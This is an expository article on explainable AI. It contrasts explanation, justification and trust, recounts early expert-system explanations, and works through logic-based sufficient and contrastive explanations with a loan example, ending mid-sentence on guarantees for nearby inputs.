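# Explaining and justifying AI decisions as a basis for trust, and what logic-based explanations can and cannot supply

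## What it means to explain, justify and trust an AI decision

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to score loan applications, sort job candidates, suggest diagnoses and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems are machine-learned models, whose behavior comes from fitting numbers to past data and which nobody can read line by line. Since the 1970s, researchers have argued that a good explanation earns such a system people's trust. Some researchers want explanations to be as rigorous as mathematical proofs, while their critics think proof is unnecessary, unreadable or irrelevant. They disagree partly about facts and partly because everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish words like "explain", "justify" and "trust".

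### A lender and an applicant

A small invented example helps to keep these ideas apart. A lender's model takes in four facts, or features, about each applicant: whether her income is high, whether her job is steady, whether she has debt, and her age. The model approves a loan if income is high and, in addition, either the job is steady or there is no debt. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

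approve = high income ∧ (steady job ∨ ¬debt)

The lender records age, but the rule doesn't use it. Ana has a low income, no steady job and some debt, and she is over 25. The model rejects her application.

### Explaining and justifying

An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output. A justification is an account of why a decision is right, or at least permitted, by some standard outside the model. Suppose a football referee awards a penalty because she saw the ball strike a defender's arm. What she saw explains her decision, but whether the decision was right depends on the laws of the game, and it might have been right even if she had guessed. In Ana's case, the rule and her recorded features explain the refusal, but they do not show that a lender ought to turn such people away or that Ana would have failed to repay.

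Writers distinguish explanation from justification in different ways. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the field can learn from the social sciences, says that a justification tells why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. Lawyers tend to treat explanation as part of justification. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a justification includes the main factors behind a decision but must also show that the decision is right and just. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) asks that an explanation let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the output. This requirement concerns only the model, so an explanation could meet it by showing exactly how much Ana's debt counted, without showing whether it should have counted.

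*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" even more broadly, for the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, considering everyone it will be applied to. A lender could have an excellent justification for using a model and still make the wrong decision about Ana.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, base one possible outside standard for a single loan on the lender's own aim. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. By that aim the correct decision is $y$, but nobody can observe $y$ in advance. The lender can at best approve whenever the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's features, exceeds some threshold $\tau$. In practice it does not know that probability either, so the actual decision depends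 on a model's estimate and on the lender's records, which may contain mistakes.

An explanation accounts for the decision the applicant received, while a justification has to connect that decision to what her features warrant, or to $y$ itself. If Ana would have repaid, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own aim, however accurately the explanation describes how the model produced it. Whether that aim is a decent one is a separate question. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that heuristic explainers, tools such as LIME and Anchors that estimate which features mattered without proving it, can point to an error somewhere near a person's case. An error near Ana's case gives her weak grounds for overturning the refusal itself.

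### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be false without its reader being able to tell. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work on language-processing software had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. For example, a shopper who picks a jar of jam because it is at eye level might say she chose it because it has more fruit. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation, that the jar was at eye level, sounds like a poor reason.

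Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst thing to show the judge.

Asking users whether an explanation helped does not show whether it was faithful to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that claims to highlight the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would do better with this tool than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would look silly and lead them to reject the wrong answers. Yet every highlight would misreport how the model worked. People also cannot judge faithfulness by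 eye, since anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation.

The same two words apply to chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. This text may read well without reflecting what drove the answer, and that concern motivates *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026).

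Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever produce a strictly faithful explanation of a large model. They argued that an explanation a person can understand only approximates the model, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. This doubt does not apply to the lender's rule, which fits on one line. Much of the dispute between the logical school and its critics is about how large a model can grow before the doubt does apply.

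### Every case and some case

The claim that age never affects the lender's decision covers every possible applicant, including people who have not applied yet. Running the model on a thousand applicants and finding no effect of age would support the claim without establishing it. A derivation, or proof, does establish it. It is a sequence of steps from premises to a conclusion, where each step follows by a rule of logic. Here the premise is the lender's rule, which makes the output depend only on income, job and debt. Any two applicants who differ only in age have the same income, job and debt, so they get the same output.

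The claim that the model approves some people who are in debt is much easier to establish. One approved applicant with a high income, a steady job and a debt is enough to prove it. Logicians call such a case a witness. Anyone can check it by running the model once, without seeing inside the model or trusting whoever found the case.

These two kinds of claim are tied together by negation. "All applicants have property P" is false exactly when some applicant lacks P:

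¬∀x P(x) ⇔ ∃x ¬P(x)

A single counterexample disproves a claim about all cases, but favorable examples prove it only if they cover every case. Three yes-or-no features, such as income, job and debt, have eight combinations. Thirty have more than a billion, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together, can avoid checking each combination separately. Given the model and the negation of the claim as constraints, it either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

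Jacovi and Goldberg noticed the same asymmetry in research on faithfulness. One suitable counterexample can show that an explanation method is unfaithful, but showing that it is faithful might require checking every possible input, so the literature contains many disproofs. The two main kinds of logic-based explanation differ in a similar way. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of a person's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, so it is a claim about all cases. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the decision, which requires only one case where changing them does so.

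### Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) warns that trust does not automatically follow trustworthiness, since people can trust a bad system and distrust a good one.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives testable definitions of trust and trustworthiness. In this account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. The contract is whatever she counts on the model to do, such as score credit correctly or avoid racial discrimination. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust requires risk, so a loan officer trusts a score only if a wrong one would hurt her and she knows it could be wrong.

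Jacovi, Miller and colleagues reserve "reliance" for trust in machines to which people attribute no intentions. Experimenters more often say that a person relies on a system when she acts on its output, which they can observe. This behavioral sense is more useful because it distinguishes reliance from trust. A loan officer whose employer requires her to follow the score relies on it but may not trust it at all. Ana's position is different, since the lender's choice exposes her to the model whether or not she would have accepted the risk.

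Trust in an AI system is warranted when it is based on the system's actual reliability for the task and changes as that reliability changes. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. A wealthy developer may build both a good model and a polished interface, so the model may work well for her. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the model if someone broke it without her knowledge. This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

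Explanations can contribute to warranted trust only if the user grasps the model's true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. A layperson facing an expert task lacks that idea, however simple the model is. The other source of warranted trust is the model's record on cases like those it will handle, which can be assessed without knowing how the model works. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also warns that explanations can mislead and that an explainable system is not necessarily trustworthy.

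### What expert systems printed

Programs that explain their advice go back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules drawn from human experts. The best known is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration. The team then had the program translate its rules into English, and Randall Davis expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

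Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give examples of the WHY and HOW commands. In one, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If she types WHY, the program prints its current goal, finding the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying. The organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs already fit the rule, so if the infection began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY prints the next goal up the chain. HOW traces the reasoning down to the evidence, and sometimes ends with a reminder that the physician supplied the fact herself.

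A printout like this is a trace, a record of the rules the program fired. Because the text comes directly from those rules, a trace is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but traces still disappointed people.

William Clancey had difficulty teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules because the program could not explain why a rule was correct. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, examines a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but this reason appears nowhere in the program, so a student who asks for it can only get the rule back. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled knowing what every word of the rule meant and still not seeing why it was right. The order of MYCIN's questions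 was equally hard to justify. The program tried rules in numerical order, so one question often came before another only because somebody had entered its rule earlier.

William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that set doses of a heart drug. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reproduces a trace in which the program adds a thyroid condition to one internal list, removes it from another and sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Much of this is bookkeeping, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse physicians than to enlighten them. The trace for a patient with high blood calcium did not explain that calcium adds to the drug's tendency to disturb the heart's rhythm. The programmer needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder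 does.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) supplied the missing justifications by having a second program write the advisor from stated medical facts and principles and record every step. The justifications could be no better than the facts someone had put in, and such facts can be wrong. Clancey mentions, for example, that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

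*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, suggests that "knowledge verbalization" would have been a better name for the early traces, and cautions that justifications can become persuasion. In a survey of 200 physicians, the MYCIN group found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. This demand for explanations doesn't establish whether they would have made the physicians' trust match the program's reliability.

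Later systems tried to show their problem-solving strategy, or to fit the answer to what the user already knew. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that critics still found the justification of individual steps inadequate, and they deny that a system is explainable just because it works with symbols.

### Five positions

Most current models contain no hand-written rules to print. Five positions compete over what people should ask for instead.

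- João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Adnan Darwiche, computer scientists of the logical school, hold that an explanation should carry a logical guarantee that what it says about the model is true.
- Cynthia Rudin, also a computer scientist, holds that important decisions call for models simple enough to read, in place of opaque models with explanations added afterwards.
- Many people who build and use language models hold that stated reasoning is useful enough for checking an answer, even where it reports imperfectly how the model got there.
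- Alex John London, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who write on the ethics and philosophy of medical AI, hold that trust should rest on tested performance.
- Many legal scholars, and some courts, hold that a lender owes someone like Ana reasons that she can contest, a demand that Huang and Grote connect with Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

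## The case for explanations guaranteed by logic

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) uses a story about two friends to show why an explanation needs a logical guarantee. Bessie and Clive apply for loans at the same bank, whose AI approves Bessie and declines Clive. When Clive asks why, the bank tells him it is because he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. Bessie is baffled because the bank gave her the same reasons for approving her loan, and Clive sues.

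The bank's model may be working properly and have used some other fact on which the two friends differ, such as debt. If so, the explanation left that fact out. What it did include fits either decision, so it can't account for the one Clive got. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think the popular explanation tools often give explanations like this, and that only explanations with formal guarantees are acceptable where the stakes are high.

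### Two definitions

The logical school's remedy is the sufficient reason, whose features settle the decision. Let $F$ be the set of all features, $v$ the values on record for one person, and $\kappa(x)$ the model's decision on any possible applicant $x$. A set of features $X$ is sufficient for the decision on $v$ if

$$\forall x\;\Big[\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\Big]$$

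In words, every possible applicant who matches this person on the features in $X$ gets the same decision. The set of all features always meets this condition, which would make "because of everything about you" a correct answer. A sufficient reason must therefore contain no unnecessary features, so that if any one is removed, the rest no longer guarantee the decision.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not the other decision?" It is a set $Y$, again with nothing superfluous, for which

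$$\exists x\;\Big[\bigwedge_{i\in F\setminus Y}(x_i=v_i)\;\wedge\;\kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)\Big]$$

Here some possible applicant differs from the person only on features in $Y$ and gets a different decision. In both definitions, "smallest" means that no feature can be removed from the set without breaking the definition, though another set that meets it may have fewer features.

Under these definitions, the bank could not have given Bessie and Clive the same explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same. If a set of features guarantees approval for Bessie, and Clive matches her on all of them, the model has to approve Clive too.

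There are two sufficient reasons why the lender's model refused Ana a loan. One is {income}, because the model refuses everyone with a low income. The other is {job, debt}, because it also refuses everyone who has debt and no steady job. Neither debt nor the lack of a steady job is enough alone. An applicant without a steady job gets the loan if she has a high income and no debt, and an applicant with debt gets it if she has a high income and a steady job.

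Ana's contrastive explanations are {income, job} and {income, debt}. A high income alone would not get her the loan, but a high income with either a steady job or no debt would. Age is in none of the four sets, so the logical school calls it irrelevant to the decision. A feature is relevant if it is in at least one set. Relevance can differ from person to person. For an applicant with a low income and a steady job, {income} is the only sufficient reason, so job and debt are irrelevant to that applicant's refusal even though the model uses both for other people.

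Darwiche and Hirth use "because" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. They allow it only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. Ana's refusal has two, so they would not say that the model refused her because of her low income, though a loan officer might. For cases like hers, they define a complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Ana's is low income, or debt without a steady job. If she heard only about her income, she might find better-paid temporary work, apply again and be refused for having debt without a steady job.

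Sufficient reasons can also reveal a bias that did no harm in the case at hand. Darwiche and Hirth describe a model for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have applied before, have good grades, have work experience or come from a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Her hometown made no difference, since her grades would have got her in anyway. Yet {exam, hometown} is one of her sufficient reasons, and this proves that hometown decides some cases:

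- Without hometown, {exam} is not sufficient, so the model must reject someone who passed the exam.
- That person can't come from a rich hometown, because {exam, hometown} would then have guaranteed her admission.
- If she did come from one, and nothing else about her changed, the model would admit her.

The same argument works for any feature in any sufficient reason, so an auditor who finds sex or race in one has proved that the model would treat two otherwise identical applicants differently.

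### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

Each of Ana's two lists can be worked out from the other. Her sufficient reasons are {income} and {job, debt}. A set that includes at least one feature from each needs income and either job or debt, which gives her contrastive explanations, {income, job} and {income, debt}. Repeating the procedure on these two sets gives back her sufficient reasons. Income is in both, so {income} is enough, and the only way to leave out income is to take job from one and debt from the other. A set that shares a member with every set in a family is called a hitting set of that family, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss at least one of those sets.

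This works for every model and every decision. If only the features in $Y$ may change, the decision can change exactly when the remaining features do not guarantee it. This happens exactly when no sufficient reason lies wholly among the remaining features, that is, when every sufficient reason includes a feature in $Y$. So the minimal sets that can change the decision are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Similarly, a set $X$ guarantees the decision exactly when no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside $X$.

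*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) traces the result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis and credits the version for machine-learned models to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and others. Reiter studied how to work out which parts of a faulty device had failed. Observations of the device yield sets of parts that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis has to include at least one part from each set.

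One consequence of this duality is that a feature is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation, a proposition stated in Marques-Silva's survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). Either list is therefore enough to show that age was irrelevant to Ana's refusal. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), the duality also often gives a faster way to find the shortest sufficient reason, which is to compute the contrastive explanations and then find their smallest hitting set instead of searching directly.

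The saving in computation is easiest to see in a decision tree, which checks one feature after another until it reaches a decision. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast way to list every contrastive explanation for a tree. Suppose the lender's tree checks income first, then job, then debt. Two paths end in approval: one requires a high income and a steady job, and the other requires a high income, no steady job and no debt. Ana differs from the first path on income and job, and from the second on income and debt, so those two sets are her contrastive explanations. In a bigger tree, one would also discard any set that contains another. Sufficient reasons can't always be listed quickly, because there can be exponentially many of them.

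### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

Finding one sufficient reason is much less work than finding them all. The usual method starts with all of the person's features and tries to delete them one at a time. After each deletion, a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a possible applicant who matches the person on the features that remain but gets the other decision. If the solver finds one, the feature goes back. If the solver proves that there is none, the feature stays out. Here is the method applied to Ana, with income first:

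| Feature deleted | Features still fixed | Applicant the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | no steady job, debt, over 25 | none | income stays out |
| Job | debt, over 25 | high income, steady job, debt: approved | job goes back |
| Debt | no steady job, over 25 | high income, no steady job, no debt: approved | debt goes back |
| Age | no steady job, debt | none | age stays out |

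This leaves {job, debt}. Now suppose job is deleted first. With low income, debt and age still fixed, the solver finds no approved applicant, so job stays out. Debt can be deleted next, because low income still rules out approval. Deleting income would leave only age, and many people over 25 get loans, so income is restored. Age can then be deleted, and the answer is {income}.

A single pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. A counterexample that shows a feature must stay also remains valid as other features are removed, since it then has fewer features to match. A model with thirty features therefore needs thirty solver calls, although each may be slow. Much the same loop finds a contrastive explanation, starting with every feature free to change and fixing each in turn only if the other decision remains possible. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev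 trace the method to work on conflicting constraints in the early 1990s, and mention that some authors see it in John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843.

So the order of deletion determines which true explanation Ana hears. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, saw the same effect with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to tell 1s from 3s and deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanation consisted of pixels at the bottom of the picture because the method had already deleted those at the top. They call this explanation perfectly correct logically but admit that it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 3. Deleting the pixels farthest from the center first gave a different explanation that was equally correct and,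 they suggest, more reasonable to a reader.

They see this freedom as an advantage, since users can say which features they would rather hear about. But a lender could abuse it by deleting an embarrassing feature first, which keeps that feature out of the explanation whenever the others suffice. Listing all the sufficient reasons would prevent this.

Asking for the sufficient reason with the fewest features could avoid the choice, but finding it is a much harder problem. On a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, the shortest sufficient reasons averaged 4.86 features, compared with 5.15 for those found by deletion. On three of the twelve datasets in that experiment, the search for the shortest ones ran out of time.

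### Turning a model into constraints

A solver can look for counterexamples only after someone has translated the model into constraints. The lender's rule is already a logical formula, but neural networks take more work. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a tiny one by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network adds them, subtracts 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero to get a number $t$. It outputs 1 if $t$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

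The awkward step is replacing negative numbers with zero, because that isn't a plain equation. The translation adds a second number, $s$, to take up the negative part, and a switch, $z$, that forces either $t$ or $s$ to be zero:

$$x_1+x_2-0.5=t-s,\qquad t\ge 0,\; s\ge 0$$

$$z=1\rightarrow t\le 0,\qquad z=0\rightarrow s\le 0$$

If the left side is 0.5, then $t$ must be 0.5 and $s$ must be 0. If it is −0.5, then $t$ must be 0 and $s$ must be 0.5.

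Suppose the inputs are $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so the output is 1. To test $x_1$, the solver keeps $x_2$ at 0 and looks for a way to get output 0. It finds one at $x_1=0$, where $t$ is zero, so the sufficient reason must include $x_1$. To test $x_2$, the solver keeps $x_1$ at 1. Now $t$ is either 0.5 or 1.5, so the constraints for output 0 have no solution and $x_2$ can be left out. The sufficient reason is {$x_1$}. A larger network needs a copy of these constraints for every unit.

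Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several other families of model that are easier to explain, because a method exists whose running time provably stays manageable as the model grows. These include decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, and monotonic models, in which raising an input never lowers the output. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine the results of many small decision trees, are hard to explain in theory, but solvers can explain fairly large ones quickly. The same is true of decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) explains them with a solver for true-or-false constraints. Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, and neural networks are hard to explain both in theory and in practice. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Marques-Silva says he has seen no improvement in computing plain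 sufficient reasons for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. He also warns that explanation programs can have bugs.

In 2018 Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche published the first work on sufficient reasons for machine-learned models. They compiled Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams, flowcharts that give the same decision as the original model on every input. They called their explanations PI-explanations, short for prime implicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, who published soon afterwards, instead put their questions to a solver one at a time and used the name abductive explanations. Compiling can make later questions quicker to answer, but the diagram may be exponentially larger than the model.

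The two groups still use different names. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". For Ana, this means the refusal depends on at least one feature in each such set staying the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two approaches on the voting record of a member of the US Congress, whom the models classified as a Republican from 16 votes. The shortest explanations needed nine votes for the Bayesian network and only three to five for four neural networks. Because the explanations were for different models, the gap shows that the networks' decisions depended on fewer votes, but it is weak evidence about which approach is better.

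### Checking LIME and Anchors

This effort would be hard to justify if the popular tools usually gave the same answers with less work. LIME makes small changes to a person's case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Anchors looks for a short rule such that, when sampled inputs satisfy it, the model almost always makes the same decision. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals.

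Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give a real counterpart to the bank story in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained a small boosted-tree model to classify animals, and it correctly classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this by the animal having no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. That description also fits a toad in the same dataset, which the model classified as an amphibian.

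The model gives each class a score and picks the highest, and these scores show what went wrong. Amphibian scores −0.0547 for an animal with a tail and 0.0079 for one without. Reptile scores 0.0290 for an animal with venom and −0.0445 for one without. The toad has neither tail nor venom, so amphibian wins by 0.0079 to −0.0445. The explanation from Anchors had left out the tail. The solver's sufficient reason has six parts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Together they keep every other class below −0.05, so reptile wins even without venom, when its score is −0.0445.

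In a larger test, the same team trained boosted trees on five datasets about people and used LIME and Anchors to explain the prediction for every distinct person. A solver then searched for a counterexample to each explanation. The table shows the share of explanations for which it found one.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
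| Lending | whether a loan goes bad | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | reoffending after prison | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | a defendant's reoffending | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German | credit risk | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Anchors did better on the lending data than on the other datasets, apparently because true explanations there could be short. Its rules averaged 1.3 features on that dataset, and the solver's repaired or trimmed versions averaged 1.4. On the German credit data, where true explanations had to be longer, Anchors' rules still averaged only 2.2 features, compared with 9.0 for the solver's versions. The check was quick, averaging between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per explanation.

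A user of Anchors could object that the test is unfair. Anchors is designed to find rules that hold on most inputs of the kind it samples, and a solver can defeat a rule with an applicant who could never exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The toad, however, was a real animal in the data. Marques-Silva concedes part of the objection in his 2023 paper, where he writes that the results are less negative on average when the solver uses background knowledge about which combinations occur. But he also cites a study that counted counterexamples, and says it found a significant chance of a wrong prediction among the inputs that fit such explanations.

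There is also a reason to count unlikely applicants, which is that leaving them out requires knowing which applicants are likely. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the training data may be unavailable, unrepresentative or out of date. A guarantee over all inputs doesn't require this knowledge, but it makes explanations longer, and some of the features they include may only rule out applicants who don't exist.

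### Shapley values and irrelevant features

SHAP, another widely used explainer, gives every feature a score instead of picking out a set. The scores come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the features are the team. Let $\varphi(S)$ be the model's average output over all inputs that match the person on the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $\varphi$ when $i$ joins the features already fixed, taken over every order in which they could join:

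$$\mathrm{Sv}(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[\varphi(S\cup\{i\})-\varphi(S)\big]$$

If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all applicants are equally likely, this formula gives Ana about −0.21 for income, −0.08 each for job and debt, and 0 for age. That seems a sensible ranking. The logical school's objection is that the formula doesn't always give sensible rankings, and the proof needs only a model with two yes-or-no features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this one:

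- If $x_1=1$, the output is 1, whatever $x_2$ is.
- If $x_1=0$, the output is −0.5 when $x_2=0$ and 1.5 when $x_2=1$.

When both features are 1, the output is 1. The only sufficient reason is {$x_1$}, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 over all inputs, 1 over those with $x_1=1$, and 1.25 over those with $x_2=1$. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 even though it guarantees the output. Fixing $x_2$ first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so $x_2$ scores 0.25 even though it is irrelevant.

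To find out how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 yes-or-no models with four yes-or-no features, excluding the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature got the largest score of all. The first figure makes reversals seem more common than they are, because one bad input out of sixteen is enough to count a model. Across all inputs there were 105,184 reversals, about one for every ten inputs. Nobody knows how often they occur in the models that lenders use, which have far more features and whose inputs are not all equally likely. Létoffé and colleagues construct examples with continuous inputs and outputs in which the scores mislead in the same way, so the problem isn't confined to yes-or-no models.

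They also propose a replacement that keeps Shapley's formula but, instead of using the average output, gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it is not. The formula then works as it does in studies of voting power, where a party's score depends on how often its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If we fix Ana's features one at a time in random order until they guarantee the refusal, income completes the guarantee in two thirds of the orders, job and debt in one sixth each, and age in none. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Under this definition, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

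Létoffé and colleagues describe a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the new scores, and compare it with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how far the two programs agreed about the top few features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement was below 0.45 on eight datasets and zero on pictures of digits, but it reached 0.84 on a small dataset about irises, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong. Low agreement counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts sufficiency as the right measure of importance.

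The new scores also lose part of the guarantee when the model is complex, because nuSHAP then checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set that passes may still fail on an input outside the sample. Proponents of logic-based explanations criticize Anchors for the same weakness.

SHAP's defenders have mostly pointed to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent paper that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries in science and business, and more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigor, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Others have suggested that experts in the subject check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone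 for complex models.

A better defense is that SHAP's scores measure something else. In the two-feature model, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25, and someone studying the model's general behavior may want to know that. But advocates of Shapley values promised more than this. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. Whether the example breaks that promise depends on what "influence" means. $x_2$ has no influence on the output as long as $x_1$ is 1, but it strongly affects the output for other inputs, which SHAP's averages include. A refused applicant who took such a score to be about her own case could spend a year changing something that made no difference to the decision.

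## How far the logical guarantee reaches

A sufficient reason is a claim about every combination of features that a model could receive. This is hard to prove for a large model, and some of the combinations may never occur in practice. Researchers have dealt with both problems by proving weaker claims, so the value of a guarantee depends on which claim they proved.

### Large neural networks

Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that solvers routinely handle problems that could take exponential time in the worst case. These include problems involving models built from decision trees, even when the models' translations into logic are large. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes experiments on boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class, trained on 21 tabular datasets. The largest model translated into 10,183 true-or-false variables and 102,611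 constraints. The experiments ran on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per explanation.

Neural networks remain much harder, and Marques-Silva has seen no progress since 2019 on plain sufficient reasons for them, the kind that hold for all inputs. However, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) made the plain method faster in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* by calculating a range of values for every unit in the network before running the solver.

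The paper's example network has two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden unit computes $x_1+x_2$ and the other $x_1-x_2$, with negative results replaced by zero. The first class's score is the sum of the two units, and the second class's score is the first unit minus the second. When $x_1$ is 0.7 and $x_2$ is 0.2, the first class scores 1.4 and the second 0.4. To find out whether $x_2$ matters, the program holds $x_1$ at 0.7 and lets $x_2$ vary. The hidden units then range from 0.9 to 1.2 and from 0.2 to 0.5, so the first class scores between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the first class always scores higher, and the program can leave $x_2$ out of the explanation without calling the solver.

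The ranges are wider than necessary. With $x_1$ at 0.7, the first class always scores 1.4, because $x_2$ adds to one unit what it subtracts from the other. The calculation ignores this connection, so it sometimes fails to identify an irrelevant feature, but it never labels a relevant one irrelevant. When it fails, the solver checks the feature with tighter constraints.

The average time per explanation on pictures of handwritten digits fell from nearly eight minutes to about two for a network with six layers of eight neurons, but rose from 73 seconds to about two minutes for a network with four such layers. No network in these experiments had more than 16 neurons in a layer, so the improvement hardly affects Marques-Silva's verdict.

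### Guarantees for nearby inputs

Work on larger networks usually proves that a decision holds for inputs close to the one in question. A distance-restricted sufficient reason is a minimal set $X$ for which

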